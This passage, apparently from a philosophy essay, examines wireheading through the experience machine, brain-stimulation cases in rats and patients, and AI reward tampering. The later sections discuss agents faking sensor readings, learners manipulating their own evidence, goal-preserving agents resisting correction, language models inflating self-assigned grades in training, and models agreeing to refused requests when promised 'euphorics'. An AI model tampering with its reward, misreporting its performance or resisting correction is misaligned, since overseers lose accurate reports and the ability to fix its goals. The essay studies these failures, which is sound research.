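A better test would follow the same people over time. Kneer and colleagues compared separate groups, so they could have missed changes that cancelled out. If 80 out of 100 people refuse the machine before reflecting and 80 refuse afterwards, nobody may have changed their mind, or 20 people may have switched each way. Researchers should record each person's first impulse, check that they have understood the offer, and ask again after a discussion and again several months later. It would help to ask separately what the person would choose, what they think would be best for them, and how sure they are.

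The arguments would have to be balanced. Half the participants could first hear Silverstein's explanation of our attachment to reality, and the other half Nozick's reasons for staying out of the experience machine, before each group hears the other side. If people's final answers depended on which argument came first, the researchers would mostly be measuring persuasion. Similar final answers from both groups would be much better evidence that reflection favors a particular answer. Ideally, most of the participants would never have studied philosophy, so they wouldn't have already learned what they were supposed to say.

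The hardest part would be giving people some idea of what they were being offered, because the closest available experiences are poor substitutes. A few hours of virtual reality would show someone what a convincing simulation is like without making them blissful, and a drug that lifted their mood might also leave them wanting more of it. Researchers could randomly assign people to try one of these or read an accurate description, then ask both groups about the machine once the effects have worn off.

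This could show how often advisors who have tried the bliss disagree with those who have only read about it, but it wouldn't settle which kind Ruth should trust. If people who had sampled something like bliss usually gave the same answer as people who had read about it, we would have less reason to worry about which kind of advisor to consult, at least for pleasures of that strength.

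## What direct brain stimulation shows about wanting, liking and endorsing

Since the 1950s, surgeons have placed electrodes in the brains of patients with depression, chronic pain and other illnesses, and a few of those patients could control the current themselves. Their experience was closer to wireheading than anything virtual reality or a mood-lifting drug can provide. Their verdicts matter because hedonists can tell people who refuse Nozick's experience machine that they don't know what they are missing. That argument would be much stronger if most people who had tried direct stimulation approved of it on reflection.

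### Rats that ignored their food

Olds and Milner's rats seem to be good evidence for hedonism. They pressed the pedal thousands of times an hour and learned a maze to reach it. Some kept pressing for 24 hours without rest, according to a Macmillan textbook caption, *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*. Olds wrote in 1956 that a hungry rat would often ignore food and stimulate itself instead. If an animal gives up food and rest for an experience, it is natural to think the experience is wonderful.

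But the same current also made rats hungry. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) describes an experiment with electrodes in a region deep in the brain that helps control eating. Every rat that started eating when the current came on also pressed at a high rate to get more of it. Many psychologists then believed that animals eat to escape the unpleasantness of hunger. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) explains that they expected a current that increased hunger to be a punishment, and couldn't see why rats would work for it.

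Berridge argues that the current made things more attractive without necessarily making them more enjoyable. A stimulated rat was drawn to food or to the pedal, depending on which was present. Olds had called these brain regions "pleasure centers", but in his last publication, in 1977, he described the question of whether they had anything like pleasure in common as "unanswered".

### Wanting without liking

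Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, distinguish "wanting" something from liking it. Liking something means enjoying it. "Wanting", which Berridge puts in quotation marks, is a pull toward something, often triggered by a sight or smell associated with it. It differs from an ordinary wish for a goal you think is worth having, though the two usually occur together. A person can "want" and like something without endorsing it.

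Berridge measured liking in rats by watching their faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. In the 1980s he shared the common view that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, produces pleasure, so he expected rats without dopamine to stop licking their lips.

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. They never ate, drank or sought any other reward of their own accord, but when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, they showed the normal facial signs of liking it, such as lip-licking. The rats could also learn to dislike the taste, so these reactions weren't just a fixed reflex.

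Berridge and Elliot Valenstein then found the opposite pattern using the kind of electrodes that rats will press a lever to activate. The current made rats eat at least four times as much as usual, but they showed no more liking for sweet tastes. If anything, they gaped more, as rats do when they taste something bitter.

The current itself may still have felt very good to the rats, whatever it did to the taste of sugar. The experiment doesn't rule this out, but it weakens the hedonist's evidence for the rats' pleasure, which was their eagerness. It shows that a current can make rats very eager to eat without making eating any more pleasant, and a current may also have made them eager to press the pedal without making that more pleasant.

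Similar gaps appear in people. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a tiny dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too small to produce any feeling of pleasure or measurable effect on the heart. The users said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

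Some drugs for Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine cells, act directly on dopamine receptors. Berridge reports that at least 15% of patients who take them develop compulsions, such as gambling, shopping or a hobby they can't leave alone. The patients don't seem to enjoy these activities any more than before, and the compulsions usually fade when doctors reduce the dose.

You can even crave something you have never liked. In another of Berridge's experiments, rats learned that when a certain lever appeared, they would get a mouthful of water as salty as the Dead Sea. They found the water disgusting and shrank from the lever. Researchers then used drugs to make the rats' bodies lose sodium overnight. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted the salt in their new condition. So if Ruth's advisor came out of the bliss machine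 desperate to go back, that alone wouldn't show that the machine had been blissful.

These results remove one of the hedonist's most vivid arguments, but they leave open the possibility of a better machine. Berridge's laboratory found several "hedonic hotspots", each about a cubic millimeter in a rat's brain, where tiny injections of opioids and certain other chemicals double or triple the signs of liking a sweet taste. Dopamine in the same places has no such effect. Pleasure therefore has causes in the brain that someone could act on directly, and Olds may have stimulated the wrong places.

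A machine that produces pleasure would be harder to build than one that causes craving. The brain's pleasure hotspots work together, so suppressing one cancels the effect of stimulating another. "Wanting" depends on larger and more robust circuits. Berridge suggests this may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. His injections increased the pleasure of something the rats were already tasting, so they don't show that anyone could produce bliss in a mind with nothing to enjoy.

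### What patients have felt

Unlike rats, people can tell us what the current feels like. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* recounts that in the 1950s the psychiatrist Robert Heath of Tulane University began implanting electrodes in patients institutionalized with epilepsy, schizophrenia, depression and other conditions. He hoped to find where in the brain their illnesses arose and perhaps to cure them. He often gave patients a button to stimulate themselves, and they typically used it eagerly.

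The best known of them, whom Heath called B-19, was a young man with depression, suicidal thoughts and a drug problem. Heath was also trying to change B-19's sexual orientation, which doctors now recognize as unethical. Heath wrote in 1972 that the current gave B-19 "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth", along with sexual arousal and a compulsion to masturbate. But this is Heath's description, and he never quotes B-19 as saying that the stimulation felt good. The stimulation also made B-19 want sex more, whereas a device that supplied the pleasure directly might be expected to replace sex.

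In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), a report on two patients, Heath concluded that people will stimulate parts of their brains at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. He therefore had reason not to treat button-pressing as a measure of pleasure.

Doctors use deep brain stimulation, in which a battery under the skin sends current to electrodes in the brain, to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Some of its side effects look like pure "wanting". Berridge describes a man in Cologne whose doctors had just switched on an electrode in his nucleus accumbens, a small region central to motivation. The man noticed no change, but remarked that he had never visited the city's cathedral and planned to go soon. He went the day after his operation. His doctors saw no signs of liking in the patients they treated this way, most of whom couldn't tell whether the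 current was on.

In another case, a woman with an electrode in a different region tried to kiss people and, according to her doctors, was in love with two neurologists. Anyone who met her on the first day might have thought the electrode was making her happy. She later went on clothes-buying binges. As the stimulation continued, she became tense and hostile, and came to believe her sons were plotting to take her money.

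Direct brain stimulation does seem to give some people pleasure. *What's in a "Smile?"* reports that electrical stimulation near the nucleus accumbens produced a smile and euphoria during surgery for obsessive-compulsive disorder. But a few moments of stimulation can't show whether the pleasure would last, or whether the patient would want a lifetime of it.

### The woman who asked for limits

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the human case most like that of Olds's rats. A 48-year-old woman had an electrode in her right thalamus to relieve chronic pain, and could adjust the strength of the current with a dial. She found that the stimulation caused erotic sensations, and at her worst she stimulated herself all day.

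According to the case report, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she neglected her family and her hygiene, developed an ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. Lone Frank's Nautilus article *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* reports that the stimulation also repeatedly disturbed her heart rhythm. Over two years she had attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself, had bouts of drinking too much water, and was almost completely inactive.

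At times she pleaded for someone to limit her access to the stimulator. Each time, she soon demanded it back.

Her behavior is a good example of craving without steady endorsement. She spent her days as if she valued the current above her children, but her pleas suggest that she didn't. The pleas went against a very strong desire, which is some reason to think they expressed what she believed was best. This evidence isn't conclusive, because her family's distress may have prompted the pleas, and her demands to have the device back may have seemed just as sincere.

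This case gives only limited support to people who reject wireheading. Frank writes that the stimulation felt so good that the woman ignored every other discomfort, and she may well have enjoyed much of it. But she was also anxious and ill, so a hedonist too would think her life was going badly and want to take the dial away. Her pleas show that someone can have nearly unlimited access to direct stimulation and still ask for less, but not that she missed reality or achievement for their own sake.

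### The man who asked for more

The case of a 33-year-old German patient offers the hedonist more support. Electrodes in his nucleus accumbens had relieved his severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. When his stimulator needed a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10. Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discussed the case in their 2012 paper *How Happy Is Too Happy?* Nautilus reports the patient's answers.

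| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts he broke into a huge smile and said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts he felt an ecstasy that was almost out of control. He and Synofzik settled on 3 volts, which would also save the battery. The next day, before going home, he asked Synofzik to turn the current up because he felt he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks.

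This case comes as close as any of these to the hedonist's prediction. The man had felt maximum happiness, returned to an ordinary mood, and wanted to be happier. He had had a night to think about it, and Nautilus mentions no frantic craving. Someone who had only read about the 4-volt setting might have been less keen.

But he asked for much less than wireheading. He wanted to be happier while going on with his life, with his perception of the world unchanged. That is closer to Hindriks and Douven's pill, which about half of their respondents accepted, than to a machine that replaces everything else. His ratings also combine pleasure with relief from severe anxiety, and we can't tell how much each contributed. Someone who was less anxious to begin with might have found 4 volts less impressive.

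Synofzik refused, telling the patient that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that a person should leave room for moods to rise and fall, so that good events can feel good. A hedonist could accept this advice if constant stimulation would dull other pleasures and leave less pleasure overall. But if the current could keep the patient's happiness at 10 permanently, the hedonist would have no reason to care whether it matched what was happening to him. Synofzik's advice would then have to rest on something besides pleasure, such as the value of feelings that suit the occasion.

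Synofzik and his colleagues say that doctors don't have to raise the current beyond therapeutic levels just because a patient wants it, and add that patients don't set their own pacemakers. Frank replies that few people understand heartbeats, but everyone is an expert on their own mood. That seems too generous, given the cocaine users who were wrong about which button they preferred. Still, it would be odd to give the patient no say in how happy he should be. Synofzik and his colleagues found nothing inherently wrong with using stimulation to make people happier. They objected to the lack of evidence that it helps, the risks, and the cost, which Frank puts at $70,000 to $120,000, not including replacement batteries.

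The patient gave in and went home at 3 volts. After a while he stopped coming to his checkups, and his doctors lost track of him. Frank wonders whether he found a doctor more willing to raise the voltage. We would most like to know whether he would have been glad of the extra volt a year later, but nobody does.

A woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder also welcomed such a feeling for its own sake. She was very happy with her stimulation even though it hadn't reduced her symptoms.

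### Whether more current leads to more demands

Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered deep brain stimulation for depression, told Frank that stimulating the reward system would produce "people who demand more and more current". She stimulates a different region, which is overactive in depressed people. Her first patient, in 2003, suddenly felt a great calm, which disappeared as soon as the current stopped. Her patients' lasting improvement came gradually and without euphoria. One of them, who had once had an alcohol problem, went home and waited to feel intoxicated, until Mayberg explained that the stimulation would not have that effect.

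Schlaepfer, who treats depression by stimulating part of the reward system, disagrees with her. He told Frank that he had never seen even mild mania in those patients, and that too much current felt at worst like too much coffee. Bewernick (2010) partly supports him. Ten people whose severe depression had resisted every other treatment received electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. After a year, five had at least halved their scores on a standard depression scale, and the group was doing significantly more things for enjoyment.

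So stimulating the reward system doesn't always make people neglect the rest of their lives, as Portenoy's patient did. These patients had been depressed for more than ten years on average, and the stimulation seems to have helped some of them enjoy ordinary pleasures again. Hedonists and their opponents can both welcome this result. It is hardly a test of wireheading, though, because the treatment was meant to restore a capacity for enjoyment, not to supply bliss directly.

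### Which testimony to trust

A patient with the current on and the same patient with it off may disagree, like Ruth's two advisors, and each has a reason to distrust the other. This conflict supports the view that reflection gives no single answer. Portenoy's patient gave opposite verdicts within a short time, and she had full experience of the device both times, so more experience wouldn't obviously have settled the matter. But the research on "wanting" limits how far the conflict extends. If independent evidence shows that a current increases craving without increasing pleasure, we can give less weight to a verdict that the craving explains, without first deciding whether wireheading is good.

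We couldn't dismiss a person's preference for stimulation as craving if they enjoyed it immensely, felt no compulsion, and calmly preferred it to everything else in their life. None of these patients was in that position. Portenoy's patient felt pleasure along with anxiety and illness, the German patient felt it only briefly at 4 volts, and many others felt none. The hedonist rightly points out that people who refuse the machine don't know what perfect, lasting bliss would be like, and the same is true of these patients.

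## Would an AI that reflects on its goals wirehead?

Unlike these patients, an artificial agent might one day be able to read the software that computes its reward, predict what would happen if it changed that software, and think the matter over for as long as it liked. Whether it would make the change depends mostly on what it wanted to begin with.

### One choice, three machines

Suppose a machine runs a bakery and a sensor counts the loaves. The machine can bake 10 loaves, and the sensor will read 10, or it can bake nothing and tamper with the sensor so that it reads 1,000. It can predict exactly what each option leads to.

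If the machine's goal is a high reading, it tampers, because tampering gives a reading of 1,000 and not tampering gives 10. It correctly predicts that there will be no bread, but bread was never part of its goal.

An AI whose goal is to make bread would bake if it expected 10 loaves from baking and none from tampering with its sensor. It may foresee that after tampering it would trust the sensor and believe it had baked 1,000 loaves, but it judges that future by its current goal, and that future contains no bread. Tomasik (2014) suggests that the difference is whether an agent uses its present or future standards. An agent that scores an action by the standards it will have afterwards can get a perfect score by rewriting them, while an agent that uses its present standards can't. Sidgwick judged the contented pig's life in much the same way, by what the person would want beforehand.

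A machine that is still learning its goal has a harder decision. Suppose it thinks that its designers want a high reading with probability *p*, and bread with probability 1 − *p*. Baking is worth 10 either way. Tampering has an expected value of 1,000*p*, so it is the better choice whenever *p* is above 1%.

| The machine's goal | Value of baking | Value of tampering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high reading | 10 | 1,000 | Tampers |
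| Bread | 10 | 0 | Bakes |
| Unsure, with a 0.5% chance that it is a high reading | 10 | 5 | Bakes |
| Unsure, with a 5% chance that it is a high reading | 10 | 50 | Tampers |

The unsure machine counts one point on the sensor as equal to one loaf, which is a large assumption. Under that assumption, very little doubt is enough to make it tamper, because it can fake a reading of any size. With a fake reading of a million, it would tamper if *p* were above 0.001%.

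Further reflection of the kind Railton describes wouldn't change either machine's goal, whether that goal is a high reading or bread, because neither machine is missing a fact or reasoning badly.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* uses a thought experiment to show that many kinds of agent would tamper with their own observations. A "delusion box" sits between the agent and the world, and can replace anything the agent observes with anything else. The agent writes the program that the box runs. The paper considers four idealized agents that have unlimited computing power and learn about their surroundings from experience.

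Their reinforcement-learning agent sets the box to show the maximum reward of 1. It doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and *r* the average reward it could earn honestly. Using the box is worth at least *P*, while leaving it alone is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), so the agent will use the box once *P* is greater than 1/(2 − *r*). That threshold is about 67% if *r* is 0.5, and about 91% if *r* is 0.9.

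The goal-seeking agent uses the box too, even though its goal sounds like that of the machine that wants bread. Ring and Orseau define its goal by what it observes and have it prefer to finish quickly, so it programs the box to display the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, makes the box show something predictable. The knowledge-seeking agent is the only one that doesn't use the box constantly, because it learns nothing from watching a display it programmed itself.

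Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments, some without full proofs, but the reasoning is convincing. An agent with a goal can still wirehead if the goal is about what it sees. A bakery machine whose goal was to *see* 1,000 loaves would tamper as readily as one whose goal was a high reading.

An artificial wirehead might not resemble Olds's rats, either. Ring and Orseau note that their reinforcement-learning agent, unlike a person on drugs, can fake its reward and still reason and take in information about the world. When they also let the environment rewrite the agent's code, the agent's perfect reward would last only as long as its program did. In a simplified case, the agent's best policy was the same as that of an agent whose only aim was to survive.

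### Goals about the world

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes a way to build agents that don't use the delusion box. The agent first uses its observations to build a model of the world, then scores its options by what the model implies about the world. Hibbard gives the example of his own dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he infers that they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they actually are. A device that showed him happy dogs would only make it harder to look after them. He can still enjoy a film, because he knows it is make-believe and doesn't let it change his beliefs about the real world.

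The proposal is hard on designers because they have to specify what the agent should care about before it has learned the model in which it will look for that thing. They might describe a person by name, address and photographs, and hope that something in the finished model matches the description. If nothing does, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard demonstrated the idea with two simple examples but didn't prove it for a broad class of agents.

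The agent's model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a plainer account of the proposal, replies that an agent with a bad model has worse problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This doesn't fully answer the problem, since an agent could tell a pistol from a hair dryer and still be wrong about whether its loaf counter works.

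*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) works out when Hibbard's argument succeeds. It divides the state of the world into the state of the agent's sensors and the state of everything else, such as the bread. If the agent's goal depends only on everything else, the agent gains nothing by tampering with its sensors. If the goal depends very slightly on the sensors, the agent has at most a very slight reason to tamper with them.

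But sensors are part of the world too, so a goal about the world can be a goal about a sensor. An agent whose goal is for a counter to read 1,000, rather than for 1,000 loaves to exist, would tamper with the counter even if its model of the world were perfectly accurate. Hibbard's argument therefore works only for goals that leave out the agent's own reward channel.

Everitt and Hutter compare wireheading with Nozick's experience machine. They say that a reward maximizer would enter the machine, while an agent with a goal about the world would not. A hedonist needn't be troubled by this comparison, because a person's pleasure is also a state of the world, located in the brain. Someone who wants only pleasure can enter the machine without being deceived about anything they care about. Hibbard shows how an agent that wants something else can avoid wireheading, but he doesn't show that wanting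 something else is wiser.

### A learner that steers its own evidence

Designers may find it easier to teach an agent its goal than to write the goal down, especially a goal like making people happy. Everitt and Hutter study an agent that treats rewards as evidence of what it should value, and they use a small chess example to show how this can go wrong.

The agent can either bring about a neutral position or lose the game. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to the hypothesis that a loss is worth −1 and 1/3 to the false hypothesis that a loss is worth +1. The neutral position is worth 0 under both hypotheses. If the agent acted on its current beliefs, it would value losing at (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3 and choose the neutral position.

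Now suppose the agent can fix its reward sensor at 1, and it considers doing so and then losing on purpose. Only the false hypothesis predicts a reward of 1 for a loss, so seeing that reward would make the agent certain that losing is good. The agent therefore expects this plan to end with a value of 1 and prefers it to the neutral position. The plan manipulates the agent's own evidence to support a goal that is easier to satisfy.

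This problem extends beyond chess. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without some further restriction, such a learner values every action exactly as a reward maximizer would. After receiving a reward of 1 in some state, it keeps only the hypotheses on which that state is worth 1, so it concludes that the state is worth 1 no matter how the reward was produced. The bakery machine with a 0.5% doubt baked only because the table held its probabilities fixed. If it treated a faked reading as evidence, it would tamper if it had any doubt at all.

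Ruth could do something similar by choosing the advisor she knows will agree with her. In both cases, the agent reflects sincerely once it starts, but the problem is how it chose what to reflect on.

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to compare the reward the agent predicts it will observe with the reward it predicts its true goal would produce. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions match for every state that might result. Losing with the sensor fixed at 1 breaks this rule, because the agent is sure it will observe 1 but thinks there is only a one-third chance that a loss is really worth 1.

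The agent can still learn under this rule. Deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change how likely you think it is to contain milk, but seeing the milk should. Tampering is like looking in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

In a toy simulation with ten possible goals, the reward maximizer always faked the highest reward. The restricted agent could usually choose only actions that didn't fake the reward. However, the proof covers only an agent that acts once and receives one reward. Everitt and Hutter also leave open how designers could guarantee that the two predictions match when the sensors are working. They warn of trouble if a high reward is itself one of the possible goals, because no reward the agent observes could be evidence against that goal.

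### Protecting a goal and revising it

A machine whose goal is to make bread might also consider switching to an easier goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that agents generally have a reason not to do this, because an agent is more likely to achieve its current goal if it still has that goal later. If the bakery machine changed its goal to getting high readings, it would stop baking, which would be a bad result by its present goal. Hibbard similarly argues that, under some usual assumptions, agents that can rewrite their goals won't choose to. Tomasik adds that an AI could guard its goals more carefully than people do, by storing them digitally with error correction.

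Bostrom lists several exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others who can inspect them will trust it, or drop part of a goal that takes up a lot of memory and rarely makes a difference. It might also have goals about its own goals, such as wanting to become an agent motivated by compassion. People often let their own goals change. Someone who decides to have a child may not care much about that future child yet, or even like children, but they expect to come to love the child.

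That last exception limits the argument's scope. The argument gives good reason to expect that reflection won't lead an agent with settled goals to wirehead, but it applies much less to an agent that regards its present goals as provisional. If a machine wants whatever it would want after learning more, it can't reject a change for producing less bread, because it hasn't yet decided whether bread matters.

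Protecting its current goal can keep an agent from wireheading, but it can also keep the agent from correcting a mistake about that goal. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that always acts on its current best guess about its goal. This agent has a reason to avoid learning, because it would pursue something different if it were better informed. In an extreme case, it would remove its own ability to learn.

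Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" leaves open whether a good argument for hedonism could change such an agent's goals. The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. But by "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends, and he allows that there may be moral facts that a fully rational agent would grasp. A hedonist can therefore accept the thesis and still say that a highly intelligent machine with baking as its final goal has overlooked a moral fact.

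Pointing this out to the machine might not help. On a view that goes back to David Hume, beliefs can't motivate anyone without some desire. Bostrom names Sinhababu among its recent defenders. If Sinhababu is right about both motivation and value, a machine could become convinced that pleasure is the only good thing and still keep baking.

### What training with reward produces

The examples so far gave the machines their goals, but real systems acquire theirs, if they have any, through training. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that reinforcement learning builds in "a brute form of hedonistic act utilitarianism", because the agent judges each action by the reward it will bring, as a utilitarian judges it by pleasure. But even if reward were pleasure, the agent would be more like an egoist than a utilitarian, because it seeks only its own reward, while utilitarians count everyone's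 pleasure.

A more serious objection is that training an agent with reward need not make it want reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it is more likely to repeat whatever it did before a high reward. This can build useful habits or a concern for bread without the agent ever thinking about reward. Evolution is a rough precedent. Tomasik describes humans as "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers". Natural selection favored ancestors who left more descendants, yet it produced people who care about art and justice and use birth control.

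Roff quotes a standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in which maximizing total reward is such an agent's "sole objective". That is a fair definition of the problem the training is meant to solve, but we can't infer from it what a particular trained system will pursue in a new situation.

As long as the bakery's sensor worked, its reading always matched the number of loaves. Rewarding the machine for one also rewarded it for the other, so training favored neither goal. The machine might have come to want bread or high readings, or it might want nothing and have only learned to knead and heat dough. Its designers could find out only by seeing what it did when it could tamper with the reading.

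But the objection no longer applies if the machine tampers *during* training. It then receives a reward of 1,000, and the training makes tampering more likely, whatever the machine wanted before. A machine that wanted bread and understood this would avoid tampering even once, as a person might refuse a first dose of an addictive drug. A simpler machine wouldn't see the danger. Tomasik, for example, imagines a light-seeking robot that ends up pressed against a lightbulb forever.

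### What pleasure could mean for an AI

Hedonists have a reason to care about an AI tampering with its reward only if the AI enjoys it. A reward reading of 1,000 is not itself a feeling, and whether the AI feels any pleasure when it gets one depends on what pleasure is.

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) discusses "language agents", which combine a language model with software that keeps written records of what the agent has observed, planned and wanted. One of these agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville, and its written goals included planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and asked what they would like to do at the party. The paper argues that on most theories of desire, the agent really wanted to hold the party.

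Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are less confident about pleasure. If pleasure is a distinctive feeling, or a quality of experiences as loudness is a quality of sounds, they see little reason to think that language agents have it. If it depends on liking or wanting an experience, language agents may be capable of it. On the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's theory, to feel pleasure is to represent your desires as, on balance, better satisfied than before. They suggest that designers could add something like this by having the agent assess, after each action, how far that action advanced its goals.

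On Schroeder's theory, someone could then wirehead the agent by making every assessment register a great success. But the party planner would have no reason to want this, because it wants a party. One AI could therefore be capable of pleasure but indifferent to it, while another could pursue high readings forever without feeling anything. Wanting and liking can be partly separate in people, and designers might separate them completely in an AI. So even a very thoughtful AI's decision to tamper or not would be poor evidence about whether pleasure is the only thing good for us.

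Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider the view that getting what you want benefits you only if you are attracted to it, not merely disposed to pursue it. They suggest that attraction might require the desire to arise in the normal way, through reasoning about the agent's basic goals, which would exclude a desire produced by a drug. This requirement is hard to apply to a language model that has learned to tamper, since the same sort of training produced all its other dispositions.

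### What language models do

Africa and Ting tried to isolate the effect of letting a model control its own reward. They trained some models that received their self-assigned grades as reward, and others that graded themselves in the same way but received an outside score as reward. On news summaries, the models that controlled their reward graded themselves 0.92 higher than their measured accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the grades had no effect on reward, the gap was still 0.55, so only about 0.37 of the inflation seems to come from control over the reward. Some of the rest may come from the accuracy measure, which compares wording with a reference summary and can give a good summary a low score.

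The gap was only about 0.20 when the models judged whether a film review was positive, which has a clear right answer. One model, Mistral-7B, still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so tampering doesn't always replace the task. All of these models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 500 rounds of training made high grades more likely without the models having to consider whether they wanted them. This is good evidence that training can instill tampering, but not that the models endorse it.

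The same is true of cheating in general. A model that cheats most of the time might reject cheating if it thought about it, just as the smoker wishes the urge would go away.

A model that talks blissfully isn't necessarily choosing bliss, either. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that when two copies of the model talked freely, they tended to drift from philosophy toward effusive gratitude and spiritual themes. This looks a little like wireheading, but the models had no task to give up. Each was also replying to a partner much like itself, so a small tendency toward warmth could have grown with every turn.

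Some researchers have offered models a choice between points and pleasure. *Beyond Mimicry (2025)* summarizes an earlier study by Keeling and colleagues, in which most models did more to avoid pain than to gain pleasure. Claude 3.5 gave up points to avoid pain but not to gain pleasure. However, the models were only given descriptions of pleasure and pain, and the wording can matter a lot. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs (2026)*, the small model Gemma-2-9b gave up points for pleasure 98% of the time when the intensity was a number from 1 to 10, but only once in 400 trials when it was a word such as "mild" or "exhilarating". A model with a stable desire for pleasure would not be so sensitive to the wording.

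The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), which shares its title with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper, comes closer to giving models a pedal. Its researchers created "euphorics", texts and images adjusted until models preferred them as strongly as possible. One text describes warm sunlight, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. The images look like noise to people. In contrived settings, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life.

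Gioino (2026) reports in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* that models choosing repeatedly among several options came to pick the one with a euphoric most of the time. Models exposed to euphorics were also more willing to carry out requests they would normally refuse if the researchers promised them more euphorics.

These results are striking, but the researchers had designed the euphorics so that the models would choose them. The euphorics also made the models report greater well-being and write more cheerfully, which is more informative because the researchers hadn't directly selected for those effects. Even so, an input adjusted thousands of times to make a model choose it may work by bypassing the model's judgment, much as the current might have made Ruth's advisor praise bricks. The philosopher Jeff Sebo told Gioino that it is also unclear whether the models express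 feelings of their own or play a character who has them.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, ran the most direct test of wireheading. They measured how a model's internal activity differed between passages about good states, such as contentment and relief, and passages about bad ones, such as dread. They could then add this difference to the model's activity to push it toward a positive state, or subtract it to push it toward a negative one. They applied one of these adjustments to OLMo-2-32B, an open model, for two turns without telling it what the adjustment did, then gave it tools to turn the adjustment on or off.

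The model rarely turned on the positive state. It switched the adjustment on at the first opportunity in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% when it hadn't experienced one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when Berg and Kaiser imposed the negative state at full strength, the model removed it on about 35% of turns, compared with 4–5% for positive states and about 7% for random adjustments. In one conversation, it removed a negative state and wrote in the same turn that it had no personal experiences.

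This counts against the idea that any model which acts on good and bad states will wirehead when it can. But the model had to work out what the adjustment did from the text it had written, and it may not have noticed that anything good had happened. The bad state may also have spoiled its writing more visibly than random adjustments did, which would give the model a reason to remove the state even if it didn't mind being in it. In a better test of endorsement, researchers would tell the model exactly what the tool does, give it a task that the positive state would interrupt, and ask it to decide beforehand whether to use the tool.

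In another experiment, Berg and Kaiser applied the positive or negative adjustment while models processed passages about one of two meaningless "zones", then switched it off and asked the models where they would like to continue. Five of the seven models tended to favor a zone linked with the positive state, even when the text was identical. In the three models they tested further, the effect was about as large when the passages described a visit by someone called Maya. These models also expected a person who had never been to either zone to share the preference. They seem to have treated the zone itself as good, not just their own state while reading about it. This is more like wanting something external than wanting a high reward signal, although nothing in the zone was actually good.

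## What a system that learns human values should do

Some researchers want AI systems to learn what people value from what they say and do, instead of being given a fixed goal. Such a system needs a rule for inferring values from that evidence. If it copies people's present choices, it will also copy the biases in those choices. If it works out what they would choose with more knowledge and thought, it might conclude that they would endorse wireheading, and provide it.

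The surveys about the experience machine show how badly copying people's choices could go. A system that assumes whatever most people choose is better for them would keep people out of the machine if its data came from the students who read Nozick's original offer, 84% of whom refused. It would put people in if its data came from the students who read Weijers's story about Boris, 55% of whom chose the machine. The two questions differ in substance as well as wording, since Boris is a stranger with an unusual past. But cleaner wording alone seems to have roughly doubled the share who accepted, and a shift that large could change the majority's choice if opinion were more evenly split.

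Allowing for human error doesn't solve the problem. A common assumption in value learning is that people choose the better option more often than the worse one, and that the log odds of that choice measure how much better it is. On that assumption, the value of the machine relative to reality is ln(0.16/0.84) ≈ −1.7 in Nozick's version and ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ +0.2 in the story about Boris. If the designers pooled the answers, a majority would choose the machine once about 87% of respondents had read about Boris, so the designers' choice of questionnaire would settle the question, perhaps without their noticing.

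To do better, the system has to determine which wording brings out what people really think, and it can't do that from their choices alone. It needs some account of how people would choose if they understood the offer and had no bias for or against it, which is already a modest form of extrapolation.

### What CEV extrapolates

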